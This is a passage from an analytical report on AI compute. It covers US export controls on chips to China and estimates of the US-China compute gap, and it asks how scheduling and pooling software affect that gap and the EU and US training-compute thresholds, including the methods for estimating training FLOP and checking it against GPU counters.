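Freeing 650 H100s for pretraining adds 1.5×10^24 FLOP in 90 days, the same as training on the H20s directly. Freeing 4,350 adds 10^25, but only for a developer that already had that many H100-class chips running rollouts. Companies with very large serving fleets often have very large training clusters too. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Google, xAI and Meta as having clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of chips. For a company with 20,000 H100-class chips in its training cluster, the swap would add 3% to 22% to its pretraining capacity. I expect the lower half of that range for agents that read a lot, and the upper half for models that mostly write long answers.

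## What the gains are worth to developers under chip restrictions

Better software that frees chips saves money for a company that can buy as many as it wants, but it gives a company limited by export controls capacity it may have no other way to obtain. A 17% increase in the requests a serving fleet handles may therefore be worth more to Alibaba than to an American rival. How much more depends on what the controls restrict and how short of chips Chinese developers are.

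### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, first applies limits to individual chips. An exporter needs a licence to send a data-centre chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more, about 30% of an H100's. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also needs a licence if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a manufacturer could split a powerful design into several small chips, each under the TPP limit, and sell more of them.

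The H20 fits under these limits, with a TPP of about 2,370, but in April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it. That summer it agreed to grant some. The H200 has the same peak performance as the H100 and faster memory. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for it from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

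That policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Fenwick. The GB300 that Reflection AI used for Beam is well above the TPP limit, so it remains under the stricter policy. The January rule also caps the quantity at half of what the exporter ships to US customers. Chinese-owned companies can't avoid the controls by taking delivery abroad, because sales to them need a licence wherever the companies are located, as BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 (Tolomia, 2026).

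Until November 2026 these companies could rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November narrows that exemption. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipping chips.

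Under the new rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American.

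The same rule formally withdrew the country caps that the Biden administration had set in January 2025 as allocations of total TPP. The Trump administration had already announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce them.

BIS counts peak performance in all of these rules, so better software lets a developer do more within the same limit. Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which would perform 1.7×10^24 FLOP in 90 days at an MFU of 30% and 2.9×10^24 at 50%. Even at 50%, they would need about ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP. The cap is therefore low enough to prevent a large training run on rented chips, whatever software the developer uses.

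Pooling software can even push a provider over the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a provider rents 700 H100s to Chinese customers at each of ten separate sites. Each site has about 11 million TPP, just under the limit. If the provider installs software that moves work between the sites, they count as one data centre with 111 million TPP, more than nine times the limit.

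A customer could still send independent jobs, such as RL rollouts, to ten unconnected providers. Nothing in Morrison Foerster's description suggests that this would link the data centres, though BIS could take a different view.

### How large the shortage is

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of the largest AI data centres in China, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They identified the rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images and used it to calculate how much power the computers inside could draw. Assuming that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling four months earlier, they estimated that the site held 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

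Their unit, the H100-equivalent, is a chip's peak performance with 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times as many as Horinger. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so Colossus 2 could have anywhere from 8 to 31 times as many, even if its own figure is exact.

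Cottier and Bye also report that Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips and 600,000 910B chips by the end of March 2026. They rate a 910C at 0.76 H100s, and a 910B is roughly half a 910C, so the total is about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, less than Colossus 2 alone has.

Chinese companies also own NVIDIA chips, which narrows the national gap. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cites a White House report that gives the United States 74% of the world's compute. If both figures are right, China has about 8%. The gap between companies is smaller, because more American companies share the larger total. Parrack estimates that a leading US developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart.

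The gap in new chips is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less compute than NVIDIA. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in June 2026, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another US think tank, of 6.89 million B300-equivalents for American output in 2026 and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei's, or 43 to 111 times less. The B300 is NVIDIA's successor to the H100 and H200.

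Part of the reason is that Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI chips need. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA's advantage in usable HBM to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, NVIDIA's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives a compute gap of about 100 times for chips built with Chinese memory.

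The last column of the table shows the result if Chinese developers raise their delivered compute 2.5-fold, the largest gain that training software could plausibly provide on a typical cluster, and American developers don't improve theirs.

| Comparison | Source | Gap in peak performance | Gap after a 2.5× gain on the Chinese side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US and Chinese developers | Parrack | 3.5× | 1.4× |
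| All compute in the two countries | Parrack | 9× | 3.6× |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | Cottier and Bye | 14× | 5.6× |
| Output of NVIDIA and Huawei | Somala and Bye | 25× | 10× |
| US and Huawei output in 2026 | Feith | 43–111× | 17–44× |

Software could nearly close the gap between individual developers, but the other gaps would remain wide, even under the table's best-case assumptions for China.

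### What happens when both sides improve

The gap in delivered compute is the gap in peak performance, multiplied by American utilisation and divided by Chinese utilisation. If Colossus 2 and Horinger both run at 20% of peak, the gap is 14-fold. If Horinger rises to 40% and Colossus 2 does not, it halves to sevenfold. If both reach 40%, it returns to 14-fold.

The most favourable case for Horinger assumes that it reaches 50% while Colossus 2 runs at 11%, the leaked figure reported for xAI's whole fleet. The gap would then shrink to a factor of about 3, but SpaceX, which owns xAI, could reverse most of that reduction by fixing its software.

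A one-sided gain also wears off as chip stocks grow. Suppose the United States starts with nine times China's compute and doubles its stock every year, while China adds one twenty-fifth as much each year.

| Years from the start | Gap without software gains | Gap if only China doubles its utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9× | 4.5× |
| 1 | 13× | 6.6× |
| 2 | 17× | 8.7× |
| 3 | 20× | 10× |

Under these assumptions, the gap returns to 9 after a little more than two years. The table assumes that Chinese companies get chips only from Huawei, so it understates China's position if they import many.

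Export licensing decisions could easily matter more than software. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those H200s would provide more than three times the computing power of all the Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026. To provide the same increase, software would have to make those Ascend chips do more than four times as much work.

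### Whether restricted developers have more to gain

Developers that use their chips inefficiently have more room to improve, and Chinese companies that train on Huawei's chips probably use them less efficiently than companies that train on Western chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. According to Somala and Bye, Huawei plans to improve the software that determines how much of the hardware customers actually use.

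This is a reason to doubt that software will shrink the gap below the published figures. Those figures compare peak performance, which assumes that both sides use their chips equally well. If Ascend chips deliver 10% of peak while NVIDIA chips deliver 20%, the effective gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 is 28-fold, and Huawei's customers would have to double their MFU to bring it back to 14-fold.

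The evidence doesn't suggest that Chinese companies using NVIDIA chips start from lower utilization. Alibaba's clusters left a lot of capacity unused, but the training jobs at NVIDIA and Reflection AI also reached only about a fifth of peak. The measurements aren't comparable enough to rank China and the United States, and the spread within each country is larger than any difference between them that the data could reveal.

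Chinese and US developers might differ more in their incentive to improve than in their starting point. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers found more efficient methods because they had less compute, whereas US developers initially put more compute into inefficient ones. He was talking about algorithms for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, but the same pressure should apply to scheduling and pooling.

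But American companies are also short of chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on how fast anyone can build AI data centres. A company waiting a year for new chips has good reason to get more out of the ones it has. If the shortage lasts, the difference in incentives between American companies and developers under chip restrictions should shrink.

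### Idle data centres and plans to link them

China also has data centres that it doesn't fully use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76% for the Horinger New Area, the district around Huawei's site. This rate measures how many racks, the cabinets that hold the computers, are occupied, not how busy the installed chips are. If a quarter of the racks are empty, their owner has spare power and floor space but still needs more chips, which software can't supply.

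Pooling could help where chips are installed but idle, and the Chinese government has encouraged it for years. Its "East Data, West Compute" programme builds data centres in the west of the country, where energy is plentiful, to serve customers in the east. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a national target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, or 3×10^20 operations per second with 32-bit numbers. That total can't be compared directly with H100-equivalents, which count 8-bit operations. In 2023 China's capacity was spread over hundreds of sites, including 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres.

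Officials have also worked on a national service to sell spare capacity from many data centres through one cloud. In December 2025 China switched on a test network that connects computing centres in 40 cities over some 2,000 kilometres. Introl's blog post *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that the network is 98% as efficient as a single data centre, but a post by a company that sells data-centre services is weak evidence for such a strong claim.

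A rough calculation suggests that the 98% can't apply to ordinary pretraining of a large model. In a 90-day run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, chips would combine their adjustments at least once every 22 seconds on average. Each set of adjustments is as large as the model, 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sending it over a link of 200 gigabits per second, the fastest that Gao and colleagues describe between separate data centres, would take 128 seconds. Keeping the loss to 2% would mean sending it in less than half a second, which requires a link nearly 300 times as fast.

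Software can reduce training traffic by combining model updates less often or compressing them, and chips can keep computing during part of the exchange. A national network is better suited to serving models, generating rollouts and producing synthetic data than to training.

One objection Parrack lists to his own argument involves a different kind of pooling, in which China might combine its compute in one project while the United States couldn't. On his figures, the effect would be modest. If five American companies held equal shares of nine times China's compute, each would have 1.8 times as much as a national project that took every Chinese chip away from its customers. That project would still be much closer to them than any Chinese company is today, and a merger of that kind would shift the balance between individual developers more than any scheduler would.

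### Training a model and serving it

Chip restrictions limit a country's other uses of AI more than they prevent any single large training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), by Lennart Heim, makes this argument, and the Horinger site illustrates it. At an MFU of 20%, its 81,000 H100-equivalents would perform 10^25 FLOP in about a week, if Huawei could use the whole site for one run. DeepSeek used slightly less compute than that to pretrain V4-Pro. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* questions whether that is technically plausible.

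The compute shortage affects the work around a training run, including research and serving customers. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a US House committee that limited access to compute constrains Chinese developers, startups most of all, and that they are also short of capital. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations of overtaking the United States. Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said that month that meeting customers' demand took up most of its resources, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research.

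If serving crowds out research, the chips that pooling frees can go to either, but the two uses don't benefit equally. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't always run experiments side by side. That speedup is close to the square root of the increase in compute. If this relationship holds for other amounts, doubling delivered compute would speed up research by about 40%.

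The capacity to serve AI models grows almost in proportion to compute. Parrack assumes that nine times the compute runs nine times as many AI workers, whether in companies or in the military. If China doubled its delivered compute and the United States didn't, the US advantage would fall from 9 times to 4.5 times. A 17% gain for China, the higher estimate for pooling across a fleet like Alibaba's, would reduce it from 9 times to 7.7 times. The same gain would make research only about 8% faster.

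Parrack also describes a scenario in which the US deliberately slows its research. If China put half its compute into research and the US matched only that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much left for serving. With China's total as one unit, the US has about nine, so it would have 8.5 left against China's 0.5. If China's delivered compute doubled to two units, each country would spend one on research, leaving eight for serving in the US and one in China. The US advantage in serving would fall from about 17 times to 8.

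Software therefore weakens limits on deployment more directly than limits on frontier training. The controls on serving were also the weakest to begin with. Heim complains that officials failed to act for months while chips suited to deployment kept flowing to China. In the January rule, BIS limited memory bandwidth, which affects serving most, as well as TPP. Pooling recovers part of the serving capacity lost to such a limit, but it can't make a chip generate text faster.

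Training could become the tighter constraint again if frontier runs keep growing. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 GPUs and cites estimates that a single model could need millions by 2030. Horinger has far fewer, and Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

### Whether efficiency defeats the controls

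Some say that chip restrictions undermine themselves. Burke writes that scarcity forced Chinese developers to become efficient. Brookings' *Ball game's over* argues that Huawei responded to the US embargo by developing its own chips and, according to its full title, the United States is out of the Chinese market.

The strongest evidence for Burke's version is that Chinese models have come close to American ones with much less compute. Osmonbekov cites a Stanford report from early 2026 in which Anthropic's best model led DeepSeek's by 2.7%. She also quotes Ameya Kanitkar, cofounder of the measurement company Larridin, who says that Chinese models handle reasonably well about 75% of the engineering tasks his company tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models.

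But better use of chips is only one possible explanation for the progress. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Better algorithms also explain some of the progress, and Burke credits them rather than schedulers. Chan puts the lag at several months or more, longer than the benchmark suggests.

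It is also hard to tell how much of the software exists because of the controls. Aegaeon solves a problem that any company with a large catalogue of models would have. Huawei has a clearer motive for Flex:ai, since it sells the chips that Chinese companies use when they can't get NVIDIA's. Even if the controls caused all of this work, the gains are too small to make the controls self-defeating. A 2.5-fold improvement would leave China with less than a third of American compute, and the controls would have to cause a ninefold improvement to close the gap.

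The opposing view is that efficiency gains leave the relative limit in place because every developer can have them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* makes this case about algorithms, arguing that algorithmic secrets leak in both directions, that the United States is probably ahead where a difference remains, and that developers need compute to make algorithmic advances. The first argument applies even more strongly to utilisation software, which companies often publish on purpose. Huawei gives Flex:ai away, Alibaba has described Aegaeon in detail, and HAMi is open source.

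A published method still has to be installed, tuned and maintained. NVIDIA's own training jobs fall well short of what its software reaches in benchmarks, so access to the software doesn't guarantee equal gains. The relative-gain argument holds only if American companies do this work, and some haven't, as the reported 11% at xAI shows. Even in the worst case for the US, Colossus 2 would still have three times the delivered compute of Horinger.

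Both sides mostly argue about who is ahead, which depends on the ratio. Heim, who wants to keep the controls, says they impose costs but do not create absolute barriers. An American lead doesn't stop a Chinese company from reaching a fixed level of compute, so it isn't enough for a rule meant to keep every developer below that level. Horinger could perform 10^26 FLOP in 72 days at an MFU of 20%, or in 29 days at 50%.

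## Thresholds that count training operations

Horinger would perform the same 10^26 operations whether it took 72 days or 29. A training-compute threshold depends on that total regardless of time, so better scheduling can't bring a run below the threshold, but it does let more developers reach it, and sooner. Utilisation still matters for estimating how many operations a run took, because one of the two usual methods multiplies by it.

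### The thresholds in force

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced despite its compute, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold.

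The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes. The amendment did not change the threshold, which is in Article 51. The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of such models have lighter duties, mainly about documentation and copyright. The threshold is only indicative. For example, a model that used 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify.

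The American thresholds are ten times as high as the EU's 10^25. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act covers the same models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The federal reporting rule from the 2023 executive order, also set at 10^26, is no longer in force.

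New York's original RAISE Act covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute. Lawmakers later dropped the cost test, which better software could have eroded. At an assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $280 million at an MFU of 20% but only $112 million at 50%. With slightly better software or cheaper chips, the cost would have fallen below $100 million, and the law would not have covered the same model.

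### Why a faster run isn't a smaller one

DeepSeek needed 9.7×10^24 FLOP to pretrain V4-Pro. That total depends on the model's active parameters and the number of training tokens, not on the chips. If DeepSeek doubled its model FLOP utilization (MFU), it would need half the chip-hours but the same number of FLOP.

| MFU | Time to pretrain V4-Pro on 4,200 H100s | Operations counted | H100s needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days |
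|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 135 days | 9.7×10^24 | 6,500 |
| 35% | 77 days | 9.7×10^24 | 3,700 |
| 50% | 54 days | 9.7×10^24 | 2,600 |

Software does change how much training a cluster can do in a given time, as the last column shows. A developer with 3,000 H100s can't reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at an MFU of 35%, but it can at 50%. It then has the same duties as any other developer above the threshold, which is how the rule is supposed to work.

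Regulators do lose some warning time when training runs finish sooner. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, estimates that developers know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run that it will cross the threshold. The regulator can use those weeks and the run itself to prepare. For a run the size of V4-Pro's, raising the MFU from 20% to 50% shortens the run by 81 days.

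Better software can also push a run over the threshold unexpectedly if the developer has fixed the training time rather than the amount of data. Suppose a developer reserves 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, for 60 days and plans to train on as much text as it can. It expects an MFU of 18%, which gives 9.3×10^24 FLOP. If its engineers remove a bottleneck in the first week and the run averages 25%, the total rises to 1.3×10^25 FLOP. The Commission therefore expects developers whose first estimate is below 10^25 FLOP to keep tracking their compute throughout training and afterwards.

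### What the count includes

The Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used outside the main training run. It bases this on recital 111, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble that mentions pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
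| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training each model whose parameters the developer merges into the final one | Training a larger "teacher" model that the new model learns to imitate |
| | Training reward models, which score another model's answers |
| | Evaluations and safety testing |
| | Recalculating intermediate results to save memory |

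For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to adjusting the model's parameters, so the two European thresholds differ in what they count as well as in size.

Under the rule on discarded samples, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the same model does both, generating the 100 samples takes more than three times as much compute as training on the 10.

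The Commission doesn't mention reinforcement-learning rollouts, but its general rule appears to include them. Erben and colleagues would also count them, since rollouts depend on the model's current state and have little value for training another model. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. A count limited to the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute.

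Counting post-training could put V4-Pro over the threshold, since its pretraining alone was only 3% short. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of its compute for the earlier model R1 on post-training. If V4-Pro's share was similar, its total was about 1.2×10^25 FLOP.

The inclusion rules also determine which uses of freed chips a regulator would see. Rollouts, synthetic data generation and small experiments are the work best suited to these chips. The first two count, but experiments don't if they improve the model only through what researchers learn from them. A developer could therefore pool its chips, run twice as many experiments and train a better model with the same official compute. The Commission has a practical reason to exclude such experiments, since it would be hard to tell which ones contributed to which model.

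The exemption for public data is easier to exploit. A developer that publishes its synthetic data no longer has to count the compute that produced it. The Commission exempts this data on the grounds that nobody can reliably tell it apart from other public text. But publishing the data helps competitors, which probably limits how often a developer would do it just to stay below a threshold.

Erben and colleagues recommended not counting the generation of synthetic data that another developer could reuse, though they noted that this conflicts with recital 111. They also proposed letting developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total. The Commission adopted neither suggestion, but it allows a margin of error.

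None of these rules counts the compute that a finished model uses to answer requests, which is where pooling adds the most capacity. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a developer can get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. He argues that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but can't govern what happens after training.

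### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers can use any method to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the number they report. The Commission describes two. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak performance of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the average utilisation. The architecture-based method starts from the model:

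C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and six is the usual number of operations per parameter per token.

In the architecture-based formula, the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters because it intends the formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. Counting all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, would give 3.2×10^26 FLOP, which is 33 times too high.

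The formula also leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which usually add little to the total. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06×10^25 from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

In the hardware-based formula, H and U must refer to the same number format. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its format. If a developer trains with 8-bit numbers and multiplies the 8-bit peak by an MFU calculated from the 16-bit peak, which is half as high, its estimate will be twice the correct figure.

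Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates for which developers had published enough information. The methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The study also cites earlier work that found the methods never more than a factor of two apart. However, if each ratio is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, a standard deviation of 0.68 means that at least one of the 23 pairs differed by more than a factor of two.

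A typical 1.4-fold difference between methods matters most near the threshold. Suppose one method gives 8×10^24 FLOP and the other 1.12×10^25. If the true figure is 10^25, both are within the Commission's 30% margin, and a developer could in good faith report the one below the threshold. Under the same margin, a model that took 1.3×10^25 FLOP to train could have an acceptable estimate just under 10^25.

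### Where utilisation decides the answer

The Commission describes U as the average percentage of "GPU utilisation" during the run but does not define that term. Monitoring tools use it for the share of time in which a chip is running any program. Erben and colleagues define it as the run's achieved throughput as a share of the chips' peak, which is MFU. Whether a model is above the threshold can depend on which definition is used.

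If a run held all 10,000 of the cluster's chips for 29 days and each chip ran at its peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, the chips would perform 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

| Value used for U | Where it comes from | Estimated training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | monitor reading | 2.3×10^25 | yes |
| 50% | the Commission's assumption in its examples | 1.25×10^25 | yes |
| 35% | measured MFU | 8.8×10^24 | no |
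| 20% | average MFU on NVIDIA's large clusters | 5×10^24 | no |

The assumed 50% utilisation is probably too high for many runs. The Commission used it for two of the eight unnamed models it cites to justify the 10^23 criterion. One is a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 H100-hours, for which the Commission gets 6.5×10^23 FLOP, the highest figure of the eight. The architecture-based method would give the same result only if the model had trained on about 108 trillion tokens. The most text the Commission lists for any of the other models is 36 trillion tokens, and with that much the MFU would be about 16%. The chip-hours may include other work, but the example shows how far an assumed utilisation can be from the actual one.

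*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful compute estimate, which the developers used to classify their Italian-English language model, also called EngGPT2, under the AI Act. The developers, at the technology company Engineering Group, trained the model on A100s, each with a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and measured MFU separately for each phase.

| Phase | Chip-hours | MFU | FLOP |
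|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | 21% | 5.5×10^22 |
| Training on long texts | 2,000 | 14% | 3.1×10^20 |
| Training on selected, higher-quality data | 12,000 | 8% | 1.1×10^21 |
| Fine-tuning and other post-training | 4,000 | about 8% | 3.6×10^20 |
| Total | 253,000 | | 5.7×10^22 |

The total is far below 10^25 FLOP and also below 10^23, the Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose models. Ciarfaglia and colleagues still classify EngGPT2 as general-purpose, which the criterion allows because it is only indicative. With the Commission's assumed 50%, the same chip-hours would have given 1.4×10^23 FLOP, above the criterion.

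The architecture-based method gives 4.5×10^22 FLOP for EngGPT2, based on about 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens. The hardware-based estimate is 1.27 times as high, a smaller gap than the average in the Joint Research Centre's study. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report 2,000 chip-hours for a long-text phase, which looks too low because the phase ran for about 20 hours on up to 512 GPUs and could have used as many as 10,240 chip-hours. Correcting this would add about 2% to the total.

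If U is an MFU that the training software calculated, it already contains the software's own count of the operations. Multiplying by the peak reproduces that count, along with any mistake in it, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that the count is correct. The close match between Beam's two estimates mostly confirms that Reflection AI kept good records of its chips and hours.

### Reading operations off the chip

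An independent check needs a measurement that doesn't rely on the model's design. Pedersen and colleagues built one from two readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide. The first is the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix circuits, called tensor cores, are working. The second is the speed of the clock at that moment, which they divide by its maximum. Multiplying the two gives the share of peak performance that the chip is actually reaching:

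counter reading = share of cycles with tensor cores active × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

For example, if an H100's tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and its clock averages 74% of its maximum, the reading is 0.5 × 0.74, or 37%. An ordinary monitor could show close to 100% for the same chip. The counter reading excludes work outside the tensor cores, but matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a typical transformer layer.

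To test the method, Pedersen and colleagues ran 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes, using several number formats on two types of chip, and compared the counter readings with the true rate. The readings were usually one or two percentage points too high, mainly because the software splits each matrix into fixed-size blocks and fills incomplete blocks with zeros, which the chip also multiplies. After they corrected for this, at least 95% of the readings for every format and chip were within two points of the true value.

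The counters matched MFU less closely on real training jobs. Across the same 608 H100 jobs, both measures averaged 25%, but they differed by an average of 6.2 points per job, about a quarter of the typical value. The gap was usually smaller for jobs on 768 or more GPUs, where it averaged between 0.3 and about 4 points depending on job size. In a roughly 30-day pretraining effort on 6,144 GPUs, the two agreed to within one point on average. The counters therefore work best for the large runs that a threshold is meant to catch.

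Some of the largest gaps came from mistakes in the training software. In the 288-GPU job, the software overcounted operations and reported an MFU of 54.3%, while the counters showed 25.6% and the corrected MFU was 18.5%. In a second job, the software treated every layer as the same type when the model mixed several, and it reported 24.5% while the counters showed 15.6%.

Errors of this size could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. For a run with 2.5×10^25 FLOP of peak capacity and the same three figures as the 288-GPU job, the estimate would be 1.4×10^25 at the reported MFU, 6.4×10^24 at the counter reading and 4.6×10^24 at the corrected MFU.

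The corrected figure is still well below the counter reading, because counters include work that the AI Act's count leaves out. In another NVIDIA job, which trained an image and video generation model, the software reported an MFU of 26% and the counters 34%. The software had left out the work of recalculating intermediate results, and including it raised the software's figure to 33%. Since the Commission lets developers omit recalculation, 26% is the better value for U, even though the chips worked at about a third of their peak.

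A counter reading is therefore most useful as an upper bound on MFU. The chips' total operations include those the model needs, so a reported MFU far above the counter reading is almost certainly wrong. A lower MFU may be correct, or the software may have missed some operations, and telling which requires the job's details.

### Shared chips and changing clusters

Schedulers and pooling software make the hardware-based method harder to apply, because they change how many chips a job has and what other work those chips do. The Commission covers only the simpler problem, a changing number of chips, for which the developer applies the formula separately to each period with a constant number and adds up the results.

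Suppose a training run uses 5,000 chips for 60 days, and the scheduler assigns it another 3,000 for 20 of those days. With a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and an MFU of 30%, the 40 days on 5,000 chips add up to 5.2×10^24 FLOP and the 20 days on 8,000 chips to 4.1×10^24. The total is 9.3×10^24, just under the European threshold of 10^25. Counting all 8,000 chips for the full 60 days would overestimate the total at 1.2×10^25, which is above the threshold.

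Hours when a job holds its chips but makes no lasting progress can cause a similar error. Beam's 18% average MFU covers only the time the job was running. Multiplying it by the full 21.9 days gives 4.7×10^24 FLOP, 43% more than the architecture-based method. The Commission doesn't say whether to count steps that a developer repeats after a crash, though the lost steps contribute nothing to the finished model.

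Counting is harder when a single chip does two kinds of work at once. According to Erben and colleagues, current tools can't separate GPU utilisation when more than one process runs on a chip. A system like the one Gao and colleagues built, which runs customer requests and rollouts on the same chips, would therefore produce one figure for both. Reserving separate chips for the work that counts would solve this but lose the efficiency of sharing. For chips that mix number formats, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak performance of the smallest format, which errs towards a higher count.

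Counting tokens avoids most of these difficulties. A rollout takes about two operations per active parameter for every input or output token, regardless of which chip it runs on or what else that chip is doing. A model with 8 billion active parameters that processes 10^12 tokens of rollouts has used about 1.6×10^22 FLOP. The developer only has to record which tokens were for training and which were for customers, and a company that bills by the token already records the customer tokens.

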